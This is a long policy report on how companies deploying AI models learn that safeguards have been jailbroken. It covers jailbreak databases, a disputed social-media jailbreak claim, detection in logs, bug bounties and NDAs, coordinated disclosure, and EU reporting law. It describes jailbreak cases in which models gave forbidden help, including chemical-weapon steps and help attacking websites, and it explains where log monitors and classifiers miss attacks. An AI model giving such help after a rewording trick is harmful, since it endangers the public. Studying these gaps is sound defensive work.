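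- MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems, with case studies and possible countermeasures. Tarnwick could use it to check that its register covers the known kinds of attack. A listed countermeasure may still have failed last week.
- The AI Incident Database collects reports of AI systems causing harm or nearly doing so. A break that researchers demonstrate in a laboratory may never qualify.
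- AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, records failures of AI models and systems and sorts them by type. It comes closest to what Tarnwick needs, but its entries typically start from a named model or system.

None of the four is meant to announce that a defensive technique has stopped working, so a deployer could follow them all and still not learn that an assumption in its register is false.

Specialised jailbreak databases come closer to what deployers need. Mozilla founded 0DIN in 2024 to reward researchers who report flaws in generative AI. 0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Pronunciation Bypass" Tactic* (2025) lists eleven affected models from seven companies. The companies probably share a weak assumption, since one tactic works on so many of their models, but the entry doesn't identify that assumption. 0DIN rates the severity as "low", but Tarnwick can't adopt that rating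 without knowing whether the tactic gets past its own filter.

0DIN published *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Escalating Persona Cookbook" Tactic* on 23 July 2025, more than four months after the finder disclosed the jailbreak on 13 March. The list of affected models includes Grok 4, which xAI released only that July, so somebody evidently tried the tactic again on newer models and found that it still worked. 0DIN reserves the full prompts for subscribers to its threat feed. Other deployers can learn from the public summary that a problem exists, but they can't easily test for it.

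### Claims on social media

Social media is usually the fastest public channel and the hardest to check. In June 2026, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator posted what he presented as a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, and the post went viral. Schneier (2026) repeated the claim as fact in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, on his widely read security blog.

Anthropic disputed Pliny's claim to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* explains that the disagreement matters to security teams because getting a model past a refusal is different from defeating the separate classifier that blocks high-risk content. People who shared Pliny's post under the word "jailbroken" obscured that distinction. The post could therefore be good evidence against one row of a register without being evidence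 against another.

0DIN gave some support to Pliny's broader claim by reporting eleven working jailbreaks of its own in Fable 5. It called this a minimum because its testing ended early, when Anthropic withdrew the model under a government order. 0DIN had found 91 in Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 in Opus 4.7, so even by its count Fable 5 was much harder to jailbreak. 0DIN has an interest in these figures, since it sells access to jailbreaks and promotes a tool that scans for them. Its count also doesn't confirm that Pliny's particular method defeated the classifiers.

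A jailbreak claim is even harder to assess when the finder withholds the method, because outsiders can't try to reproduce it. The developer's denial may not help much, since the developer also has a reputation to protect. Tarnwick shouldn't rewrite its register based on such a post alone, but it should search its logs the same day, because once a working prompt is public, people will try it on every chatbot they can find.

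### The deployer's own logs

Tarnwick's logs are its only source of information about its own customers, and they may contain evidence of a break that nobody has announced. But when a safeguard misses a harmful answer, the customer looks ordinary and satisfied in the log, so staff have to look for indirect signs.

One possible sign is a shift in the refusal rate. Suppose the assistant handles 20,000 conversations a week and refuses 1% of them, about 200. That count typically varies by about 14 (the square root of 200) by chance. When the researcher sent thirty reworded requests, the assistant refused four, which raised the week's total to about 204, well within that variation. If the rewording had failed, the assistant would have refused 28 or 29, bringing the total to nearly 230, which someone might have noticed. A break lowers the rate noticeably only when many people who were already getting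 refusals switch to a method that works.

A model update can have a much larger effect. In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.5 refused 8.3% of harmless requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 1.1%. A deployer that tracked only refusals might have mistaken this improvement for a broken safeguard. In the same tests, the share of safe answers to the most dangerous requests fell slightly, from 95.8% to 94.3%, and the large fall in needless refusals could have hidden this decline. An update can also increase the number of blocked replies with no new attackers, since Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those of earlier models. Sending the assistant the same test requests every day helps a deployer tell a change in the model from a change in its customers.

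The order of events within one account is often more revealing than the overall rate. Tarnwick could look for customers who get several refusals and then a long answer on the same subject. Some of them will be honest shop owners who rephrased a question after a needless refusal. The check will also miss attackers who perfected the method on another company's chatbot, because they will leave no run of refusals.

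Disagreement between a probe and a classifier is a second sign. If the probe's score is high but the classifier finds nothing wrong, an attacker may have disguised the wording without hiding the signal inside the model. Raw counts of such disagreements are nearly useless, however, because harmful traffic is so rare. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's conversation turns would violate its harassment policy, for example. Suppose 100 in a million exchanges are harmful, and the probe flags 80 of those along with 1% of the harmless ones:

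false alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 10,000

Normally the classifier clears the probe's 10,000 false alarms and confirms the 80 real ones. If a new attack fools the classifier on all 80, its disagreements with the probe rise from about 10,000 to 10,080. Chance alone moves that count by about 100, so nobody would notice the rise on a chart. Staff would do better to read the few dozen exchanges that the probe scored highest and the classifier cleared.

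If a system runs the classifier only on exchanges the probe has flagged, the operator never sees the reverse disagreement, in which the classifier catches something the probe missed. The operator can also run the classifier on a random sample of the remaining traffic, but in this example a sample of 10,000 exchanges would contain on average only 0.2 of the 20 that the probe missed. Scores from before a model update are also no guide to what is normal after it, because activation patterns differ between models. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model for this reason.

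Even without access to probe scores, Tarnwick could run its own filter on customers' questions and compare the results with the developer's blocks. If the developer blocked a group of replies to questions that the filter had classified as harmless, that would suggest the filter is missing something.

The third sign is a cluster of near-identical prompts. Copies of a universal jailbreak often share most of their wording and differ only in the request. To find them, Tarnwick can strip out names, numbers and web addresses, measure how much text each pair of prompts shares, and group the closest matches. The researcher's thirty requests covered unrelated topics, so sorting by subject would have separated them, but grouping by wording might have put them together if the jailbreak didn't vary the text too much.

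Most clusters are harmless. Hundreds of customers may paste the same error message or copy a question from Tarnwick's own help pages. Staff can narrow the search to clusters that span several accounts and contain prompts that received long answers with code. A cluster shows only that people are using the same wording, so somebody still has to read the answers to learn whether an attack worked. An attacker who uses another AI system to reword every copy may not produce a cluster, and the first person to use a new method won't produce one either.

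Developers can search for patterns across far more traffic than any one deployer sees. OpenAI lets companies that serve many end users attach a "safety identifier" to each request, so that OpenAI can trace behaviour to one person and act against that person alone. If Tarnwick's vendor offered something similar, Tarnwick would have a good reason to use it, because without it the vendor might respond to one user's attack by restricting the whole assistant.

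### Comparing the channels

The last column of this table is a judgement based on the cases above, because there are too few to calculate an error rate for any channel.

| Channel | Who supplies the news | Usual delay | What they withhold | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Academics, institutes and developers' own researchers | Weeks or months after discovery | Working prompts | Often sound for the models tested; may not apply to the deployer's product |
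| System cards and notices | The developer | Launch day, after testing has finished | Attack details, and sometimes which safeguard failed or by how much | Admissions are usually reliable; omissions are common |
| Government institutes | Expert testers working with the developer | Launch day to several weeks later | Attack details, and sometimes any account of their own | Reliable, but testers may have access that real attackers lack |
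| Independent trackers | Nonprofits and security companies | Weeks after launch | Often the exact prompts | Good for comparing vendors; finding no jailbreak may only mean that the attacks were weak |
| Databases | Finders and the staff who review their reports | Four months in the 0DIN example | Full prompts, except from subscribers | Useful for known attacks; rarely identifies the assumption that failed |
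| Social media | Finders, and people repeating them | Hours or days | Sometimes the whole method | Least reliable; often confuses one safeguard with another |
| The deployer's logs | Its own staff | Whenever somebody looks, always after the attack | The developer's probe scores | Many false alarms, and quiet attacks leave little trace |

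## How finders report a broken safeguard and when they publish

The researcher who found the rewording method wrote to Tarnwick first. Tarnwick can retrain only its own filter, so somebody also has to tell the model's developer, and perhaps other developers whose models share the weakness. The researcher will eventually want to publish, too. Software companies have had a routine for reporting and publishing flaws for decades, but people who find jailbreaks often have to improvise, and their choices largely determine when a deployer learns of the attack.

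### Coordinated disclosure in software

In coordinated disclosure, a finder reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes after an agreed period called the embargo. This gives the vendor time to write a fix before attackers learn of the flaw, and the deadline discourages delay.

Some flaws affect several vendors, and the finder may not know who they all are. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has handled such cases since 1988. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) presents its process as a model for AI. CERT/CC accepts the finder's report, works with the affected vendors on fixes, helps arrange the embargo and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out. Embargoes traditionally lasted a few months. Finders could privately tell other affected parties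 during that time, and no single vendor could suppress a finding permanently.

Reporting an ordinary software flaw to an AI company can go smoothly. Rai, in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*, describes how researchers at Hacktron AI, a security start-up, got into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account and the company's private code repository. They were taking part in OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws. They proved their access without exploring sensitive information, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities. One flaw was in the software that runs OpenAI's community forum, so other organisations that use it also had reason to want to know about the flaw.

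A broken AI safeguard fits this routine less well. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that data, rather than a programmer's logic, shapes a machine-learning model, so its vulnerabilities are often hard to identify precisely but can be easy to exploit. Nobody can tell when a flaw is fixed if they can't say exactly what it is, so an embargo that lasts until the fix has no clear end. The weakness may also exist in models that the finder never tested. After AISI reported a universal jailbreak in spring 2026, the vulnerability-disclosure newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) described such findings as "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs".

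### What a report has to contain

A developer can do very little with a message like "I jailbroke your model". In 2025 Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors from computer science, law, security and policy proposed a standard form for reporting flaws. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel summarise its contents: the system affected, the time of the test, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, the policies it violates, and tags that help the recipient decide what to handle first. They also recommend stating how often the undesirable output appears for relevant prompts.

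The researcher's report to Tarnwick would therefore give her result as 26 answers from 30 requests. That result is consistent with a true success rate between about 70% and 95%, by a standard calculation (the 95% Wilson interval). She should state how many times she tried each request, since 26 successes at the first attempt are more serious than 26 after fifty attempts each. She should also send the same 30 requests in plain words, so that readers can tell how much the rewording contributed. The model answered 5% of plainly worded requests in Tarnwick's June test, so one or two answers out of 30 would be normal.

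Developers also need to know exactly which system the finder attacked. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts, including staff at several developers. The developers told them that a model's name is not enough. Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or other companies' products. Most forms still ask only for the model's name or leave other details to a free-text box. If the researcher wrote only the model's name, the developer might test the model without Tarnwick's filter and instructions and get a different result.

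Recipients also want to know whether the finder has published or is about to, because that changes how quickly they must act. Of the forms in the survey, only CERT/CC's and Google's include this question.

A report is far more useful if it demonstrates that the attack works. OpenAI says a reliable demonstration helps its engineers isolate a bug and see when an attacker could exploit it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). Anthropic's ordinary security bounty pays nothing for a report that lacks the detail to reproduce the problem. But the evidence for a jailbreak can be dangerous, because it is a working prompt and the harmful answers it produced. A careful finder redacts the answers and sends the prompt only through a secure channel. If the output is child sexual abuse material, even keeping or submitting it as proof may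 be a crime, and Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found that few reporting systems warn people about this.

### Which developers accept jailbreak reports

Many researchers whom Longpre, Zhu and colleagues consulted didn't know which reporting channels existed. The forms in the twelve reporting systems vary in length, with seven fields in one and 53 in another. Only three of the systems let the finder stay anonymous, and nine allow public disclosure.

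Anthropic has been paying for jailbreaks longer than the other developers here. In August 2024 it invited experienced researchers to apply for a bounty and gave everyone else an email address for reporting safety problems. The following year it offered a bounty for universal jailbreaks of classifiers it had not yet deployed. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes the current programme, which runs all year and pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Finders must apply, and those accepted must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). They receive the questions and free access to a model with the same classifiers as Anthropic's most advanced public model.

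Anthropic has published some of what its paid attackers found, such as the apparent universal jailbreak that turned out to be an implementation error, but it decides what to publish. Its terms allow it to share or publish anything participants submit, indefinitely. Participants may not disclose a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has resolved it.

OpenAI has a similar bounty for outputs that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and participants also have to sign an NDA. Its separate bounty for software vulnerabilities pays more. Help Net Security reported that in November 2026 OpenAI raised the base reward for a critical flaw in a core product to as much as $30,000. An exceptional finding can earn $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses. OpenAI also applied the new rates to reports it had not yet paid for. The highest award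 is almost five times what Anthropic pays for its most valuable jailbreak, though OpenAI's award is for software vulnerabilities rather than jailbreaks.

The researcher's method gets the assistant to help attack websites, so neither weapons bounty covers it. She would have a better option if Tarnwick's assistant ran on Claude Fable 5. On 1 July 2026, Anthropic announced a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model on HackerOne, a platform that companies use to receive reports of flaws (Quartz, 2026). Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA. Finders may report the same jailbreak to other affected vendors, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

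Anthropic allows publication in the cyber programme but forbids it in the biological one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure explains this better than any difference in risk, because the cyber programme followed the US government's suspension of access to Fable 5. They may be right about the timing, but Anthropic could also have a reason to treat the two subjects differently. Defenders routinely publish software vulnerabilities so that others can repair them, and there is no equivalent repair for a pathogen.

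Other large developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) limit any such programmes they have to conventional security problems, such as access to another user's account. Google makes an exception for three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines, but sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere.

xAI directs reports about its models to an email address. Barton-Cooper learned how little that can achieve. He discovered a universal jailbreak on 9 September 2025, confirmed within about three days that it worked on three of four leading models, and began reporting it that month wherever he could find a channel. In October he wrote to xAI. His screenshots included redacted evidence that its model had given clear, step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received an automated reply and nothing more. Later Grok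 models resisted the same jailbreak much better, but nobody has confirmed whether xAI acted on his report.

### Confidentiality and grading

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to keep their bounties but change the terms. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, an AI safety non-profit, and has had a report ignored. Gleave heads FAR.AI, the organisation behind the leaderboard of jailbreak tests, which also tests models for developers and governments. Neither is a neutral observer, but Anthropic's published terms confirm their account of its NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also quote a similar clause from OpenAI's NDA, which makes all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications" confidential.

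A developer has good reason to keep a working prompt secret, at least until it has a fix. But the NDAs cover much more than the prompt and have no end date. Even years later, a finder who signed Anthropic's NDA could not tell the public that a jailbreak had once worked. The finder might also be unable to warn a second developer whose model had the same weakness, and couldn't warn a deployer such as Tarnwick without Anthropic's permission.

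Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when payment is uncertain. Some people evidently won't sign. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, one commenter on the forum Hacker News wrote that the work suited their interests but that an NDA was "a lot to ask". This is weak evidence of how many skilled finders stay away, because people content with the terms have less reason to comment.

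Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement. Finders would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but could describe their work in general terms after a repair or a set period, as the agreement specified. They could also notify governments and any other developer whose models the jailbreak affected. This would protect almost everything an attacker could use. It would cause the developer some embarrassment, and an expert might occasionally be able to reconstruct the attack from a general description.

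Their other complaint is that developers grade the reports themselves. Anthropic decides at its "sole criteria and discretion" how much harmful information a jailbreak revealed, using a scoring guide that it keeps internal. The company has two reasons to give a low grade, because it also pays the bounty and may want to tell customers that its safeguards withstood testing. Gleave knows staff at many developers, but he still finds that the developers dispute how severe a jailbreak is, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee to act.

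Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a public scoring guide, detailed enough for a specialist to tell whether a finding qualifies, with an appeal to an independent expert. The developer's leadership would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would publish how often this happened. Developers have made some progress on common standards. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released a shared method for rating cyber jailbreaks, according to Kumari, in *Explained*. But if developers apply the method to their own products and nobody can appeal, they can still decide doubtful cases in their own favor.

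### Google's reason for excluding jailbreaks

Google has said a disclosure programme is the wrong way to handle jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It asks people to report jailbreaks through its products' built-in tools instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some fixes are quick, because some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

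Both claims can be true. After Tarnwick's researcher sent in her thirty requests, an engineer might train a classifier in a few days to recognise that style of rewording. Making the model refuse harmful requests however people word them could take years, if anyone manages it. Google seems to mean the complete repair, whereas Barton-Cooper and Gleave mean the quick one. A slow repair isn't a good reason to decline reports, because the longer a weakness will last, the more a developer gains by hearing of it early, when it can still add monitoring or limit what the model may do.

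Google's alternative, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried, is also badly suited to serious findings. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and mark it as unsafe, but receives no acknowledgement and can't follow what happens next. There is a separate form for legal complaints, where the user explains why the content is unlawful in their country, but Google doesn't guarantee to act on it. Both tools deal with a single answer, so the researcher would have no way to explain that one method of rewording had produced 26.

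The work of handling reports is a better argument for caution. The UK AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, a joint project with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), examines how far the methods of software security can help with AI safeguards. The two agencies broadly welcomed the new bounties in September 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They hoped such programmes would help developers keep safeguards effective after release and encourage researchers to report what they find. They also warned that sorting and managing the reports could take a lot of work, and that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer.

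The agencies distinguish programmes that pay for reports from those that only accept them. Rowe notes in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that the agencies drew on the NCSC's existing guidance for software and on AISI's experience of judging a public contest to attack AI agents. They advise developers to start with sound security management, because a company that can't handle ordinary vulnerabilities may mishandle a jailbreak report too. Developers should review their own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses they find before inviting outsiders. They should then define what counts as a success, give each report a unique number and make the finding easy to reproduce. Developers who follow this advice will waste less time on duplicates and on problems they already knew about.

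The agencies left several questions open, including how to handle an attack that works on many companies' models and how to judge a weakness without knowing where a deployer has used the model. Tarnwick could help with the last one. The developer may consider a list of weaknesses in a shopping plug-in trivial, but Tarnwick knows how many of its customers run that plug-in.

Developers may also avoid a formal channel to reduce their legal risk. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could later help someone sue the developer for negligence. A company that never acknowledges a report leaves less of a record. Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer no direct evidence that this explains any developer's silence, and outsiders would see the same silence if the safety team were understaffed.

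### Reporting a flaw that several vendors share

If the rewording method works on models from four developers, the researcher could fill in four forms, each with different questions and secrecy rules. Many finders wouldn't bother, and a developer that hears first has little commercial reason to help its competitors. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass on reports, even when other companies' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

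The 2025 proposal by Longpre and his co-authors deals with this through a Disclosure Coordination Center. Finders would send the standard form to the center, which would pass each report to everyone who might need to act, including data suppliers, model developers and application makers. The center would also set the publication date for sensitive flaws and consider requests for more time. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Ruth Appel explains that one report can matter to many companies because models trained on similar data, or built to similar designs, tend to have the same flaws.

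Finders also need legal protection, because the testing itself may break a company's rules. Terms of service often forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, and a company could read either ban broadly enough to cover safety research. Longpre and his co-authors drafted language for a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against finders without evidence that they broke the published rules for testing. They also want companies to stop closing finders' accounts as punishment. Tarnwick could adopt such a promise immediately, but it wouldn't bind the developer, whose terms the researcher may also have violated by sending thirty forbidden requests.

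FLARE-AI is a free, open-source tool that puts much of the proposal into practice. Researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other institutions released it in July 2026. The finder first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the tool explains where to report the material but doesn't send the report itself. The researcher would answer no, yes and no, and the tool would then show questions about malicious use and skip those about an actual incident.

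FLARE-AI requires a finder to fill in only six fields, though she can fill in up to thirty. When she names the affected models, the tool suggests developers, security agencies and databases to notify. She picks the recipients, and the tool sends them all the same machine-readable report. One possible recipient is CERT/CC, which can then coordinate the vendors as it does for software vulnerabilities. She can also download the report and handle disclosure herself, in which case the tool keeps no copy. This design reduces the risk that attackers will steal a collection of unfixed jailbreaks.

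FLARE-AI makes reports easier to send but can't ensure that developers read them. Its creators consulted staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and several organisations have promised to connect their systems to it. After security researchers tried early versions on real flaws, the creators clarified confusing terms and added missing options. They have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or quicker repairs. Most of the people they consulted were in North America and Europe, so the form may work less well for finders elsewhere.

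Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a permanent clearinghouse to take over the work that FLARE-AI leaves to finders and developers. It would verify finders' identities, grade their reports against a common standard, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would have a limited period to make repairs and could exchange training data for their classifiers through the clearinghouse. Afterwards, the clearinghouse would help finders publish, pay them from a fund financed by the developers, and release figures on how long each model's repairs took.

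A clearinghouse could end the practice of developers assessing their own failures, but only if it were independent of the companies that paid for it. It would also need excellent security, because it would hold working attacks on many models. The FLARE-AI paper warns that stores of flaw reports attract attackers, and that any central body needs rules that parties with competing interests can trust.

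Some developers can share information through the Frontier Model Forum, under an agreement it brokered among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to publish how much they use the agreement. Outsiders can't tell how soon, if at all, a member that learns of a jailbreak tells the others.

### Publishing when no complete repair exists

Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software can usually wait for the patch before publishing, but a broken safeguard may never be completely repaired. In that case, the finder has to either publish while the weakness remains or keep quiet indefinitely.

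Delaying publication keeps the method from people who couldn't have found it themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking, and a published prompt would save such people a lot of effort. Kevin Curran, a professor of cyber security at Ulster University, told Rowe that AI can quickly turn a published demonstration of a software flaw into a working attack, which leaves defenders less time. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks gives a lower score for discoverability when a trusted finder keeps the method confidential.

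But keeping an attack secret protects less if other people can find it too. Using only public techniques, FAR.AI found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models it tested. An embargo wouldn't stop an attacker who could do the same, but it would leave deployers relying on a broken safeguard. Long delays also frustrate finders. In 2026 an independent researcher published six Microsoft vulnerabilities, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave present as a warning of what can happen when a company threatens finders or breaks its promises to them.

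A rough calculation shows how much depends on what the finder publishes. Let *k*₀ be the number of people misusing the method before publication, *k*₁ the number afterwards, and *a* the share of deployers who respond by switching off whatever the method exploits. If attackers spread themselves evenly across deployers, publication reduces misuse when

*k*₁ × (1 − *a*) < *k*₀

Suppose that 20 people already know the method and that 100 would use it if the researcher published the full prompt. Misuse would then fall only if more than 80% of deployers responded, which is unlikely. If she published only that rewording defeats refusals, perhaps 30 people would work out the rest, and misuse would fall if a little over a third of deployers responded. If she could warn deployers without any new attackers finding out, every deployer that responded would reduce misuse.

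These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out the longer-term benefits of publication, such as pressure on the developer and better research into defences. It still suggests that the usual argument over early and late publication mixes up two kinds of information. The researcher can publish what deployers need to know (which assumption failed, on which models and how often) fairly early, and withhold the prompt, which is what attackers want, for as long as it works.

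Barton-Cooper did something similar with his own jailbreak. He started reporting it in September 2025 and didn't publish an account until the second half of 2026. Even then he left out the prompt and offered a fuller private report to developers and government institutes. Readers can use his published success rates to compare how well different models resisted the attack. But because he waited, deployers of the affected models went without that information for most of a year, and some of those models had successors by the time he published.

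A fixed date would prevent an embargo from drifting like this. The researcher could give the developer three months and agree to an extension only if the developer named a specific measure it needed more time to finish. "We are still working on robustness" would not qualify, because a developer could truthfully say that forever. If someone else published the prompt first, she should immediately release the information that deployers need, since the embargo would no longer keep the prompt from attackers.

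### When deployers find out

Tarnwick's place in the order of notification depends on which arrangement the finder uses.

| Arrangement | Who hears first | When a deployer like Tarnwick hears | When the public hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC, for software | The vendors affected | During the embargo if the finder or CERT/CC counts it as affected; otherwise with the public | When CERT/CC publishes its advisory, after the fix |
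| Anthropic's biological bounty | Anthropic | When Anthropic chooses | When Anthropic chooses, if ever |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Anthropic, and any other affected vendor the finder tells | Possibly early, if the finder regards it as an affected vendor | At a time the finder agrees with Anthropic |
| Disclosure Coordination Center (proposed) | Everyone in the supply chain who may need to act | Before the public, since makers of applications are on the list | After a delay that the centre sets |
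| FLARE-AI | Whomever the finder selects | Only if the finder or another recipient tells it | When the finder or a recipient publishes |
| Clearinghouse (proposed) | All affected developers and relevant government bodies, at the same time | No separate place in the order | After a limited embargo |

Only the plan by Longpre and his co-authors specifies that companies like Tarnwick are told about a flaw before the public. FLARE-AI may eventually do the same. Its creators' list of future work includes flaws that spread to companies that, like Tarnwick, depend on another company's model.

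Coordinators have a reason to keep deployers off the list, because every additional recipient might leak the details. Suppose each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking the working prompt. If only five developers receive it, the chance of a leak is about 0.5%. Adding 2,000 deployers raises that to roughly 87%.

Deployers can act on much less detail. Tarnwick could have switched off code repair after reading two sentences: "A method of rewording gets this model to answer most requests for help with attacking websites. We don't yet have a repair." If that notice leaked, attackers would learn that such a method exists, but this would do much less harm than a leak of the prompt. Developers are best placed to send the notice because they know who their customers are, and a finder usually doesn't.

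Until developers do this routinely, Tarnwick's best chance of hearing about attacks early is to be easy to reach. It can publish an address for reports about its assistant and promise not to pursue people who test it in good faith. It also has to decide in advance how to handle reports about the underlying model, which it can't repair. A sensible rule would be to acknowledge each one within a day, number it, forward it to the developer with the finder's permission, and check the same afternoon whether Tarnwick's own filter stops the attack.

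## What the law requires developers and deployers to report

Nobody has to warn Tarnwick when a finder publishes a jailbreak of its assistant. The European Union and three US states require developers to report certain AI failures, but these duties generally apply only after serious harm, and the reports go to government offices. The main exception is an EU product security law that also requires companies to warn users, but it probably doesn't cover an assistant that runs on a website.

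To see where the duties begin, suppose the researcher publishes her rewording method and Tarnwick finds no sign that anyone has misused it. Then suppose a customer uses it to get the assistant's help breaking into a rival's online shop, which Tarnwick also hosts. He steals the names and addresses of 3,000 shoppers and shuts the shop down for four days. Tarnwick has customers in the EU and in all three states, and it rents its model from one of the largest developers.

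### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on "providers". Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that a provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Tarnwick's developer is the provider of the model, and Tarnwick is probably both the provider and the deployer of the assistant.

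Article 55 of the Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Their providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". According to Recital 115, this duty arises when the development or use of a model causes a serious incident. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A jailbreak that nobody has misused has led to none of these, so the developer doesn't have to report it as an incident.

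The break-in is harder to classify. Four days of lost sales may not be "serious" harm to property, though the theft of personal data might count as a breach of fundamental rights. The developer would also have to judge whether the assistant's help led to the break-in or the customer would have managed without it. The Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 helps little here, because it explains the separate reporting duty for high-risk systems and expressly excludes Article 55 (European Commission, 2025). The Commission has since published a reporting template for general-purpose models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the template makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may reassure developers that worry about lawsuits.

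Article 53 comes closer to what Tarnwick needs. It requires developers to give companies that build on their models enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations, and to keep it up to date. Tarnwick could argue that answering 26 of 30 forbidden requests is a limitation. But the Act's list of minimum contents, which covers items such as intended tasks, input formats and training data, doesn't mention safeguards. The Act also sets no deadline for updating the documentation after an attack breaks one. Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to answer requests for further information, normally within 14 days, but Tarnwick would need to know of a problem before it could ask about it.

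The Act requires deployers to monitor a system and report problems with it only if the system is high-risk. They must tell the provider and the authorities if it presents a risk, and report serious incidents immediately. High-risk uses include ranking job applicants and assessing people's credit, so an assistant that answers billing questions and repairs code almost certainly isn't high-risk. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as ranking job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

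### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Its safety chapter replaces "without undue delay" with a number of days for each kind of harm:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
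- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The developer then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

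These periods run from the day the developer becomes aware of the model's involvement, which might never happen in the break-in. Tarnwick has the logs and the complaint from the shop's owner. The Code requires signatories to watch news reports, research and incident databases, and to give customers a clear way to report incidents. The Code can't require Tarnwick to use that channel, because Tarnwick isn't a signatory.

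The published jailbreak might matter under another part of the Code. Before releasing a model, signatories send the AI Office a report that assesses the model's systemic risks and explains why the remaining risks are acceptable. They also promise to update the report if something materially undermines that explanation. A universal jailbreak that yields instructions for biological weapons could require an update before anyone has been harmed. A jailbreak that only helps people attack small websites probably wouldn't, since the Code covers risks on a much larger scale.

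### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products on the EU market. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available. The reports go to a national computer-security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

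These requirements apply only if a jailbreak meets three conditions. First, it must affect a product, and a service that people use only through a website doesn't count. If Tarnwick also distributed the assistant in a downloadable plug-in, the plug-in would count, along with any remote processing that Tarnwick had designed for it. The rented model still might not count, because Tarnwick didn't design it.

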